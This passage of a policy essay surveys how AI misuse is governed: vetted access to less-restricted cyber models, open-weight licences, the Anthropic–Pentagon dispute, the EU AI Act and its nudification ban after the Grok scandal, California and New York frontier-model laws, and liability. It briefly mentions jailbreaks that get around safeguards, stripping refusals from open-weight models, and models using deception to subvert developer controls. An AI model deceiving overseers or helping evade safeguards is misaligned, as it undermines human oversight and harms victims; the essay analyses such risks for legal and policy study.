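Canadian critics disagree about reform. CIPPIC, a law clinic that works on internet policy, thinks voluntary promises like O'Leary's are inadequate. It points to the gap between OpenAI's commitments and its practice, and calls for enforceable legal obligations. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, worries about excessive obligations. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, she asks how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". A legal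 duty with penalties for missed threats, but none for mistaken reports, would push companies towards reporting almost everyone their systems flag. Any such law would also need to limit what companies pass on.

### Letting the tester in

Trusted access reverses the usual order. The company investigates the customer first and then removes safeguards, so the check comes before the harm.

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. According to its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Customers can also apply to use Anthropic's products with adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's policy states that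 a block does not by itself mean that a customer broke the rules, which is fair because a security tester's legitimate work will trigger the same safeguards as a thief's.

OpenAI announced its access programme for approved defenders in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* in February 2026, and divided those defenders into two tiers in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes both tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders general-purpose models for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a repair works. Daybreak Red is for more advanced defence and for offensive tasks, including much of a penetration tester's work.

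Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) gives figures for how the models responded to requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login:

| Model | Share of advanced requests it responded to |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model | 1.5% |
| The version for Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95% |

Blue members do hardly better than the public on these requests, so a tester who needs a working chain of exploits has to qualify for more access. OpenAI launched a newer specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November 2026, according to its *Safety* news page. OpenAI restricts its strongest general model, Astra, in a similar way. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the broadly released version does defensive tasks, and that OpenAI has not opened all of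 the model's cyber abilities to everyone.

The figures for GPT-5.6 also show how much now depends on the vetting. If a share $v$ of thieves get themselves approved for the permissive model and the rest use the general one, the share of their requests that get a response is

$$0.95v + 0.015(1 - v)$$

With perfect vetting, thieves get responses to 1.5% of their requests. That rises to 2.4% if one thief in a hundred passes the check, and to about 11% if one in ten does. Once more than roughly 1.6% of thieves pass, most of the responses that thieves receive come from the model meant for defenders. Real thieves would also jailbreak the general model, which would get them more responses from it, and not every response is a working exploit. Even so, a developer that measures refusals carefully but never tests its vetting may be missing the larger risk.

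Vetting can't rule out that an approved tester will later attack a company that never agreed to a test, so the developer still has to monitor the work. But vetting does establish the tester's identity, so an approved tester who turns to crime is much easier to find than someone who signed up with a false email address, and the tester presumably knows this.

This protection reduces honest users' privacy. A security tester has to prove their identity and describe the work. If the developer then monitors the sessions, its records will list unrepaired flaws in the clients' computers, and attackers would have good reason to steal those records.

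Exceptions to usage policies also raise a question of fairness. When OpenAI considers one, it looks at the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. A bank with a legal department can document all of these quickly. A student or a volunteer who maintains free software may have nothing to show except their code, although attackers are just as interested in that code. The first of five aims in OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan is "democratizing cyber defense", but every document OpenAI requires to serve the fourth, "preserving visibility and control in deployment", makes the first harder to achieve.

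### Licences for downloadable weights

All these controls depend on the customer using the developer's servers, and people who download an open-weight model don't. Meta can prohibit much the same uses of Llama 4 as other developers prohibit on their services, and its licence requires anyone whose rights it terminates to delete the model. But Meta has no account to suspend and no conversations to review. To enforce the licence, it would have to learn of the misuse from someone else, identify the person responsible, sue in a country whose courts will help, and then trust that no copy remains.

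A licence still has some effect on companies that have assets and a reputation to lose. A business that wants to sell a product built on Llama will have its lawyers read the terms, and an investor may ask about them. The makers of a nudify app are less likely to worry about the terms, particularly as they can choose a model with no such terms. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict how people use the model.

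### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Acceptable-use policies forbid criminal uses, which most people would accept, but they also forbid many legal ones, such as writing erotic fiction and political campaigning. Customers who dislike these rules can usually go elsewhere, so the rules rarely cause a public argument. They did in 2026, when the customer was the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War).

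Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) covers the dispute through the appeals court's opinion.

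On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, although the department could have bought another company's model instead. Three days later, the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also apply to defence contractors when they work for the Pentagon, so the refusal affected Anthropic's business with other companies.

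The government has a serious argument about accountability. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and voters can remove the politicians responsible, but nobody elected Anthropic's management. If every supplier could add its own conditions, a commander would have to know the rules of a dozen companies as well as the law of war, and a dispute over what "autonomous" means might arise in the middle of an operation. In the military, lawyers and commanders judge how a weapon is used, and its manufacturer has no veto.

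On the other side, a supplier who declines a job does not take power away from the state, which can hire someone else or pass a law. Much surveillance law predates machines that can read everything a population writes, so a use may be lawful only because nobody has considered it yet. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model is unreliable. Like Anthropic, OpenAI sets limits of this kind. It forbids the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and requires human judgment over the use of force.

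The argument for the company is strongest when the government has other suppliers and the limits are in the contract from the start.

The government's argument is strongest when a company tries to change the terms of a system that troops already rely on. But in this case, Anthropic was defending limits it had kept in its terms, and the department wanted them removed.

Courts have so far disagreed on what the government may do in response. The department made its two designations under separate legal powers, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in northern California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had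 "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law.

Neither ruling obliges Anthropic to sell its model for every lawful use. The Washington decision concerns the consequences of refusing. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. If the September ruling stands, a developer can still write limits into its government contracts,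 but it will have to weigh them against the possible loss of its other defence-industry customers.

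## What do AI laws ask of model providers, system providers and deployers?

A developer can rewrite its acceptable-use policy at any time, and the people its customers harm can't enforce that policy. AI laws give companies duties that their contracts can't remove, and let public authorities investigate and fine those companies. The broadest is the EU AI Act, which the EU amended in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

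A company's duties depend on whether it is the model provider (the developer), the system provider or the deployer, and one company can have several of these roles. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model generally counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and offers that system to others. A developer that runs its own chat service is therefore both model provider and system provider.

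| Who has the duty | What the duty is | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Assess and reduce systemic risks (Article 55) | The most capable general-purpose models | From August 2025 |
| System provider | Manage risks, including those of foreseeable misuse (Article 9) | High-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer | Follow instructions, supervise the system and keep logs (Article 26) | High-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
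| System provider and deployer | Not supply or use systems for "nudification" (Article 5) | Any AI system, with conditions | From 2 December 2026 |

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

How the Act treats a system depends largely on its *intended purpose*. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Because sales materials count, a provider that advertises a nudify app as a way to undress people can't avoid that purpose by calling the app a photo editor in the manual.

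Article 3 defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. In safety engineering, a similar phrase covers drivers who trust lane-keeping too much, but ISO 21448 excludes deliberate abuse. Article 3 neither excludes deliberate abuse nor mentions malice, but some customers of almost any useful product will predictably try to do harm with it. The Omnibus supports reading the definition to include deliberate misuse, at least for nudification, because its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the binding text) treat attempts to get around safeguards as foreseeable.

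The European Commission's *Article 9* requires system providers to consider foreseeable misuse. For example, an employer might use a tool that ranks job applicants to screen out women who might become pregnant. The tool's provider must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the tool as intended, then evaluate the risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must also account for what it learns from monitoring the tool after sale, and adopt measures that reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

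Providers have some room to argue that they must estimate the danger from discriminatory employers but need not do anything about it. Read alone, paragraph 2 of Article 9 supports this argument, because it calls for measures against the risks identified in its point (a), which mentions only intended use. However, paragraph 5 calls for eliminating or reducing the risks evaluated under the whole of paragraph 2, as far as technically feasible. Reading the Act to require action on these risks makes more sense, since there is little point in making a company measure a danger that it may then ignore. Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, similarly takes the Act to require both anticipating foreseeable misuse and applying state-of-the-art measures.

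Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, the provider of the hiring tool could remove the option to filter by age and sex, but it couldn't stop a manager from ignoring the ranking and rejecting the women. The provider's tests must show that the tool performs consistently for its intended purpose, but the article doesn't expressly require a red team to try to abuse the tool.

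Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, which is its greatest limit. Some of these systems are regulated products or safety components of them. The rest are used in areas that the Act lists, which the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. Ordinary chatbots and typical products for finding flaws in software are in none of these categories. Article 9 will therefore require the provider of the hiring tool to plan for dishonest employers, but it does not require the provider of a chatbot to plan for thieves.

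### When a deployer becomes a provider

A company can take on a provider's duties without building anything from scratch. Under Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces in its amended form, a deployer or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
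- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system, such as a general-purpose chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A recruitment agency that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants would thus become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider would no longer count as the provider of the agency's version, but it would have to give the agency documents, technical access and information about known failures. It could avoid this duty by clearly specifying, for example in its terms, that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

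This rule makes sense for the recruitment agency, which knows what it wants the tool to do. Someone who turns the same chatbot into a phishing kit also changes its purpose, but the rule doesn't apply to them because phishing isn't a high-risk category.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that people who modify a model become model providers only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Training an open-weight model to stop refusing takes far less, so the person who removes its safeguards will usually not take on a model provider's duties.

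### How much requested harm can deployer duties reach?

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think that following the instructions could create certain risks, they must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them.

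These duties suit a deployer that wants to behave properly but might be careless. They also help an organisation deal with an employee who acts in bad faith. If a recruiter uses the hiring tool to discriminate, the logs may show which requests they made. The provider's instructions will do little to restrain a deployer that is determined to do harm, though a regulator may be able to use that deployer's logs.

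Article 26 also forbids police from using facial recognition on recorded footage in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a threat of one, criminal proceedings or a missing person. Officers may not, for example, use it to identify everyone at a peaceful protest without such a link. Searches for a suspect generally need authorisation from a judge or similar authority within 48 hours, and police must document every use. A developer's misuse thresholds hardly cover this kind of harm, where an institution makes the request, but the deployer's duty addresses it directly.

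But the duty isn't yet in force. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems in the listed areas to 2 December 2027 and for those in regulated products to 2 August 2028, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Where public authorities such as police forces use such systems, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

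The other, permanent gap is that the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out anyone who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity. Article 2 also exempts "purely personal" use, as shown in the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Request | Is the requester a deployer? | Will Article 26 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A teenager asks for a fake nude of a classmate | No | No |
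| A thief asks a chatbot for an exploit | Perhaps, if theft counts as professional activity | No, because the chatbot isn't high-risk |
| A company's staff ask a chatbot for fraudulent emails | The company is | No, for the same reason |
| An employer uses a hiring tool to screen out women | Yes | Yes, from December 2027 |
| A police force identifies peaceful protesters | Yes | Yes, from December 2027, or later for older systems |

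Deployer duties can therefore cover harm by employers, police forces and other institutions, but they cover very little of what thieves, fraudsters and private abusers request. Extending Article 26 to private people would not help much, because a duty to keep logs is unlikely to deter a thief and would burden millions of honest people who use chatbots at home. The more serious gap is that companies that misuse ordinary AI systems have no duty to keep records under this article, even though they are deployers and could do so.

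Some deployer duties extend beyond high-risk systems. Since August 2026, for instance, deployers have had to label deepfakes, which are realistic but fake images, audio or video. The woman in a fake nude can still be humiliated when people see it, even if they know from the label that it is fake.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not settle a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, even if one arose in Europe.

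### Systemic risk from the model

The developer of a frontier model has a duty even if the model has no high-risk purpose. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The European Commission can also classify models below that threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as capability, number of users and access to tools.

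*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (red teaming), which Article 9 does not expressly require. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as risks that need attention. A model provider must therefore deal with both, even when a user asked for the harm. It can assess the risk without first deciding whether an event was misuse or misalignment.

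The definition of a serious incident in Article 3 is similarly broad. It covers an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to harm such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law. If a system wrote an exploit that shut down a hospital, the event could qualify even though the system did what the user wanted. MIL-STD-882E would exclude the same event because it covers only "unintentional" harm.

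The definition of systemic risk limits this duty. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread at scale. A model that helps novices make a biological weapon clearly raises such a risk. Phishing is a less clear case, because much weaker models can write a convincing email. Recital 110 mentions the spread of illegal content, which could support a wider duty, but a recital can't override the definition in the binding text. An exploit produced for a single thief would not meet the definition, although a model's general ability to produce exploits for anyone who asked might.

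Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to address four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI later adopted the same four in its Frontier Governance Framework. For each risk, a signatory must define in advance what level of risk is acceptable, test the model, apply safeguards, and justify its decision in a report to the AI Office. If a model is involved in a serious incident, the signatory must send an initial report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health.

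The code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Companies outside the code must still meet Article 55 and show adequate compliance in another way. The Omnibus clarifies that the code has limited legal effect and doesn't create a presumption that its signatories comply.

The Act is less clear about harm from tests inside a company. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, but Article 55 covers risks from a model's development. A regulator could reasonably argue that the Act applies to a case like the Hugging Face break-in, and a developer could reasonably dispute that.

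### Grok and the existing laws

The code's four risks don't include fake nudes, and neither did the Act's original list of prohibited practices. In the last days of 2025, large numbers of users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, often women, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Some of the pictures were of children. X belongs to the same group of companies as xAI, and users could make these requests in public replies to the photographs. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) attributes the problem to a loophole created by updates to Grok's image-editing tools, and notes that people have since cited the case as a reason to monitor safety controls continuously.

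Several authorities acted in January and February 2026, using laws that they already had:

- The British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, to establish whether X had protected people in Britain from illegal content.
- California's attorney general began an investigation and ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing such images, citing state laws on intimate images and unfair business practices.
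- The European Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features.
- The British and Irish data protection authorities began inquiries into the use of people's personal data, with the Irish authority acting under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

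Indonesia and Malaysia also temporarily blocked Grok.

The AI Act played almost no part in this response. The European Commission noted in a review of the Act's prohibitions that their enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026 and that countries were still choosing their authorities. It also found a potential gap in how the Act dealt with AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate content, according to *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026).

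The other laws could apply to Grok partly because it was built into X. The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so those duties would not apply to a small website that offered the same function. Data protection law would apply to the small website too, but it addresses how companies use personal data and doesn't specify how an image generator should refuse a request.

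### The ban on nudification

The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus did not change the list of prohibited practices. Several political groups in the European Parliament and national governments then proposed adding intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes. Negotiators agreed on the change on 7 May 2026, and the European Commission announced the agreement the same day in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the global outrage over Grok. The recitals refer more generally to the widespread use of systems that generate such material, which had begun before the scandal, and do not name Grok.

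The new rule covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A parallel rule covers child sexual abuse material. For system providers, the ban applies in either of two situations:

- **Purpose.** The provider intends the system to generate or manipulate such material.
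- **Missing safeguards.** The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and correct reported misuse.

The ban therefore covers both nudify apps and general image editors with inadequate protection. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the Parliament's *AI Act* press release. That description fits apps whose purpose is to undress people without their consent. For general-purpose systems, the rule is closer to a safety requirement with a severe penalty.

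The recitals list measures providers could use, such as cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and images, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Developers already use these safeguards, but the ban makes reasonable ones compulsory for systems that could foreseeably generate the prohibited material. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider may therefore need test results, as it would for a safety case, and may have to improve its filters as better ones become available.

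The law doesn't set a numerical threshold for "reliably". If people make 20,000 attempts a day to undress someone with an image editor, and its filters stop 99% of them, the system still produces 200 fake nudes a day. Whether that is sufficient could depend on what the best available filters achieve, how the remaining 1% get through, and how quickly the provider responds to reports. A provider that leaves a published workaround open for months will have a weaker defence than one that faces new workarounds daily and closes each within a day.

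Deployers break the rule only if they use a system *for the purpose* of making the prohibited material. A fashion company that edits ordinary photographs with an unprotected tool doesn't break it, although the tool's provider may. A company that generates a nude by accident doesn't break it either. A blackmail gang that gets around a well-protected tool's filters could be in breach because of its purpose, if its activity counts as professional. But a private person who makes a fake nude of a classmate or former partner isn't a deployer, so the ban on use doesn't apply. The Omnibus leaves room for prosecution under criminal law.

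The ban also applies to open-source systems, as Osborne Clarke's text of Article 2 shows. However, it covers AI *systems*, and under the Act a model without an interface or other components is only part of a system. A developer that publishes only model weights could therefore argue that it hasn't supplied a system. Under the recitals, any corrective measures should take account of how the provider released its system, for instance as open source.

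The ban may also miss many of the images that caused the Grok scandal. The recitals exclude realistic pictures of partly dressed adults if no intimate parts are visible and there is no sexually explicit activity. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini would often be legal under this provision, even if she found it humiliating, while one of her in transparent clothing would be more likely to be banned. Lawmakers had a reason for this limit, since a broader rule could have covered virtual clothes fitting and some satire, but women whose pictures fall outside the ban must rely on other laws.

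Consent also makes the ban narrower than a refusal to generate any nudes. A provider may offer a tool for making intimate images if it has appropriate means to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person pictured. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a model can't determine whether that person agreed. The recitals make the provider responsible for building a process that can, or else for preventing the images.

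Breaching the Act's prohibitions can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, an independent guide to the Act. If Grok produced such images today, the AI Office would have exclusive authority over its provider on two grounds: the same group of companies develops the model and the system, and the system is part of a very large platform. The office can demand information, inspect premises and impose daily penalties on a company that doesn't cooperate. A national authority would normally handle a small nudify app built on another company's model.

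### California and New York

The best-known American laws on frontier models place duties on developers and have no equivalent of Article 26. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model before release, and regularly send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

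In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which had its own definition of "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Amendments in 2026 replaced most of the original definitions, and the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it | RAISE Act after the 2026 amendments |
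|---|---|---|---|
| **Scale of harm** | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses, from one incident | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | As in California |
| **Harm that a user directs** | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons | Creation or use of CBRN weapons | As in California |
| **Harm by a model acting autonomously** | Cyberattacks and crimes such as theft, without meaningful human oversight; evading control | Serious crimes without meaningful human intervention | As in California |
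| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Both states cover user-directed and autonomous conduct, but not for every kind of harm. In California, expert help with a biological weapon counts even if a person controls every step, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang used model-written exploits to cause $2 billion of damage and supervised the whole attack, the harm would be large enough but might not fit the definition. The same damage could qualify if the gang gave an agent a target and left it to work alone. These definitions therefore differ mainly in how they treat human supervision of the model, which is separate from whether a person asked for the harm.

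SB 53 also excludes information available in a substantially similar form from a public source other than an AI model. This resembles the baselines developers use to measure how much their models add. A weapon recipe copied from a textbook would not count, but a model's help in correcting a novice's mistakes in following it might.

California's SB 53 has stricter reporting rules for deception by a model than for successful misuse. Developers must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This applies even if nobody has been hurt. But if a user gets weapons instructions through a jailbreak, the law requires a report only once a catastrophe results. New York's original text would have required earlier reports, covering unauthorised use and critical failures of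 a developer's controls where these showed a greater risk of critical harm. The amended Act follows California's list instead, so regulators may learn less about safeguards that fail without causing immediate harm.

The original New York bill also banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed the ban. Both states now mainly require developers to explain their precautions, keep their promises and report serious incidents, whereas Article 55 of the EU AI Act directly requires them to mitigate systemic risks.

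President Donald Trump tried to weaken state AI regulation with an executive order in December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he called for legislation to establish a single national framework. But an executive order can't by itself repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding them by early December 2026. Unless a court or Congress intervenes, developers must comply with SB 53 now and prepare for the RAISE Act to take effect in January.

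## When are users, deployers and developers liable in criminal or civil law?

EU and American AI laws mostly place duties on companies, so older law covers the person who requested the harmful output. Criminal courts can punish that person, and civil courts can order them to compensate the victim. Both can also hold the model's deployer or developer liable, but under rules that judges developed for drug wholesalers, gun makers and careless landlords.

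### New tools for old offences

Someone who breaks into a company's computers with an exploit written by a model commits the same offence as someone who uses one they wrote themselves. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a 25-year-old man a suspended prison sentence for crimes that included making malware with help from chatbots. Japan had made it an offence to create a computer virus in 2011, before chatbots could write one. Chat histories may also help prosecutors, because they can record a user's plans, which few criminals otherwise write down.

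Courts have treated child abuse images similarly. The Florida Attorney General's Office (2026), in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, mentions a man serving a 135-year sentence for possessing such images, some of them AI-generated. Another defendant in the state faces 100 charges, 46 of them for AI-generated images.

Legislators have had to fill some gaps in the law, especially for fake nudes of adults. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish one without the person's consent. In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further by making it a crime to create such an image or ask someone else to create it. These offences apply to private abusers, whom the AI Act's ban on using nudification systems does not cover.

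Developers can also sue users. In July 2026 xAI sued a user, accusing them of bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). In a suit like this the developer presents the user as the wrongdoer, but the suit doesn't settle whether the safeguards were good enough.

Deployers are liable for what they do with a model, as they would be with any other tool. An employer that screens out women breaks discrimination law whether a manager or a model ranks the applicants. Employers also generally have to compensate people whom their staff harm in the course of their work. The company that sold the tool may be liable too. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant's discrimination claim against Workday, which sells screening software, to go ahead on the theory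 that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

### Offences aimed at the tool

A legislature can also ban a tool, so that the police can act before anyone uses it. In February 2025 the British government included such an offence in its Crime and Policing Bill. It covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a program "made or adapted" to create child sexual abuse images, and carries a maximum sentence of five years.

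A general image model that produces abuse images only after a jailbreak would fall outside this offence, because its developer made it for other purposes. Someone who retrains an open-weight model on abuse images would fall within it. That person usually has none of a model provider's duties under the AI Act, so the offence fills a gap. It also creates a problem for honest testers, who need to find out whether a model can produce illegal images. In November 2025 British ministers proposed letting authorised bodies run such tests without breaking the law.

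Legislators can't simply copy this approach for hacking tools, because defenders need them. Britain's Computer Misuse Act instead makes it an offence to supply a program or data while *believing* that someone is likely to use it for hacking. The supplier doesn't have to want the hacking to succeed. A company that has checked a security tester's credentials can plausibly say it believed hacking was unlikely, but one that gave working exploits to everybody would find that harder to argue.

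### Why complicity seldom reaches a developer

Most legal systems punish people who help with somebody else's crime. A getaway driver, for instance, is guilty of the bank robbery. A developer whose model wrote an exploit for a thief has helped in the ordinary sense, but complicity also depends on the helper's state of mind. Under American federal law, an accomplice must take an active step to assist the crime and intend it to succeed.

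The US Supreme Court applied these ideas to companies in two recent civil cases about aiding and abetting, and it relied on criminal law to decide them. A prosecutor would face the same difficulties and would also have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt.

After an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, a victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The family alleged that the companies knew the group recruited and raised money on their platforms, and that their algorithms recommended its posts. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because liability required conscious and culpable participation in the attack, and the companies had treated the group much like their billions of other users. Justice Clarence Thomas noted that criminals also use mobile phones and email.

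In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico argued that American gun makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers for the drug cartels. A federal law protects gun makers from most suits over crimes that other people commit with their guns, so Mexico had to show that the companies had aided the illegal sales. The court unanimously found that it had not. Mexico hadn't identified particular illegal sales the makers had assisted, and their failure to police the dealers more strictly didn't count as help. Making guns that appealed to cartels didn't count either, because lawful buyers liked them too.

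A developer that sells to millions of people, knows that some of them write phishing emails and has imperfect filters looks a lot like the defendants in these cases. The comparison is inexact because Twitter carried messages that the Islamic State had written, whereas a model writes the exploit itself. The court in *Taamneh* also left room for liability where a company sells "such dangerous wares" that supplying them to a terrorist group could amount to aiding an attack. It cited a 1943 case about a drug wholesaler that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. A developer that kept serving an account whose every request concerned breaking into hospitals would be closer to the wholesaler than to Twitter.

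US federal law makes it a crime to teach people how to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends a violent federal crime or knows that the particular pupil intends one. The offence therefore wouldn't easily fit the developer of a chatbot that gave a stranger the same instructions, even though the danger would be the same.

A company knows and intends things only through people. When an automated service answers the thief in seconds, no employee has read the request, so a prosecutor can't point to anyone who knew about the theft. This changes if staff review the account, realise that it belongs to a thief and leave it open. A developer that monitors its users therefore acquires knowledge that could later count against it. American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the defendant believed that a fact was probably true and took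 steps to avoid confirming it.

The English and French standards for assisting a crime would be easier to meet against a developer than the American one. Under England's Serious Crime Act 2007, a person can be guilty without wanting an offence to happen if they believe that it will happen and that their act will assist it, though acting reasonably is a defence. French law punishes people who knowingly help. In 2021 France's highest court held that a company could be complicit in crimes against humanity if it knew of them and its actions helped, even if it only wanted to keep its business running. The case concerned Lafarge, a cement maker accused of paying armed groups in Syria. However, a developer's general awareness that some customers are criminals still falls well short of knowing about a particular crime.

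### The investigations in Florida and Paris

Prosecutors in Florida and Paris have begun to test how far these rules extend. On 21 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier (Schneider, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*, 2026). The attack killed two people and injured five. Uthmeier said the accused gunman had asked ChatGPT what type of gun and ammunition to use, and when to go to campus to encounter more people (Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026).

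Uthmeier said when he announced the investigation that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Florida law treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as being as responsible as the person who commits it, but the state's standard jury instructions require the helper to have consciously intended the crime. ChatGPT can't be a defendant, so prosecutors would need to find that intent at OpenAI.

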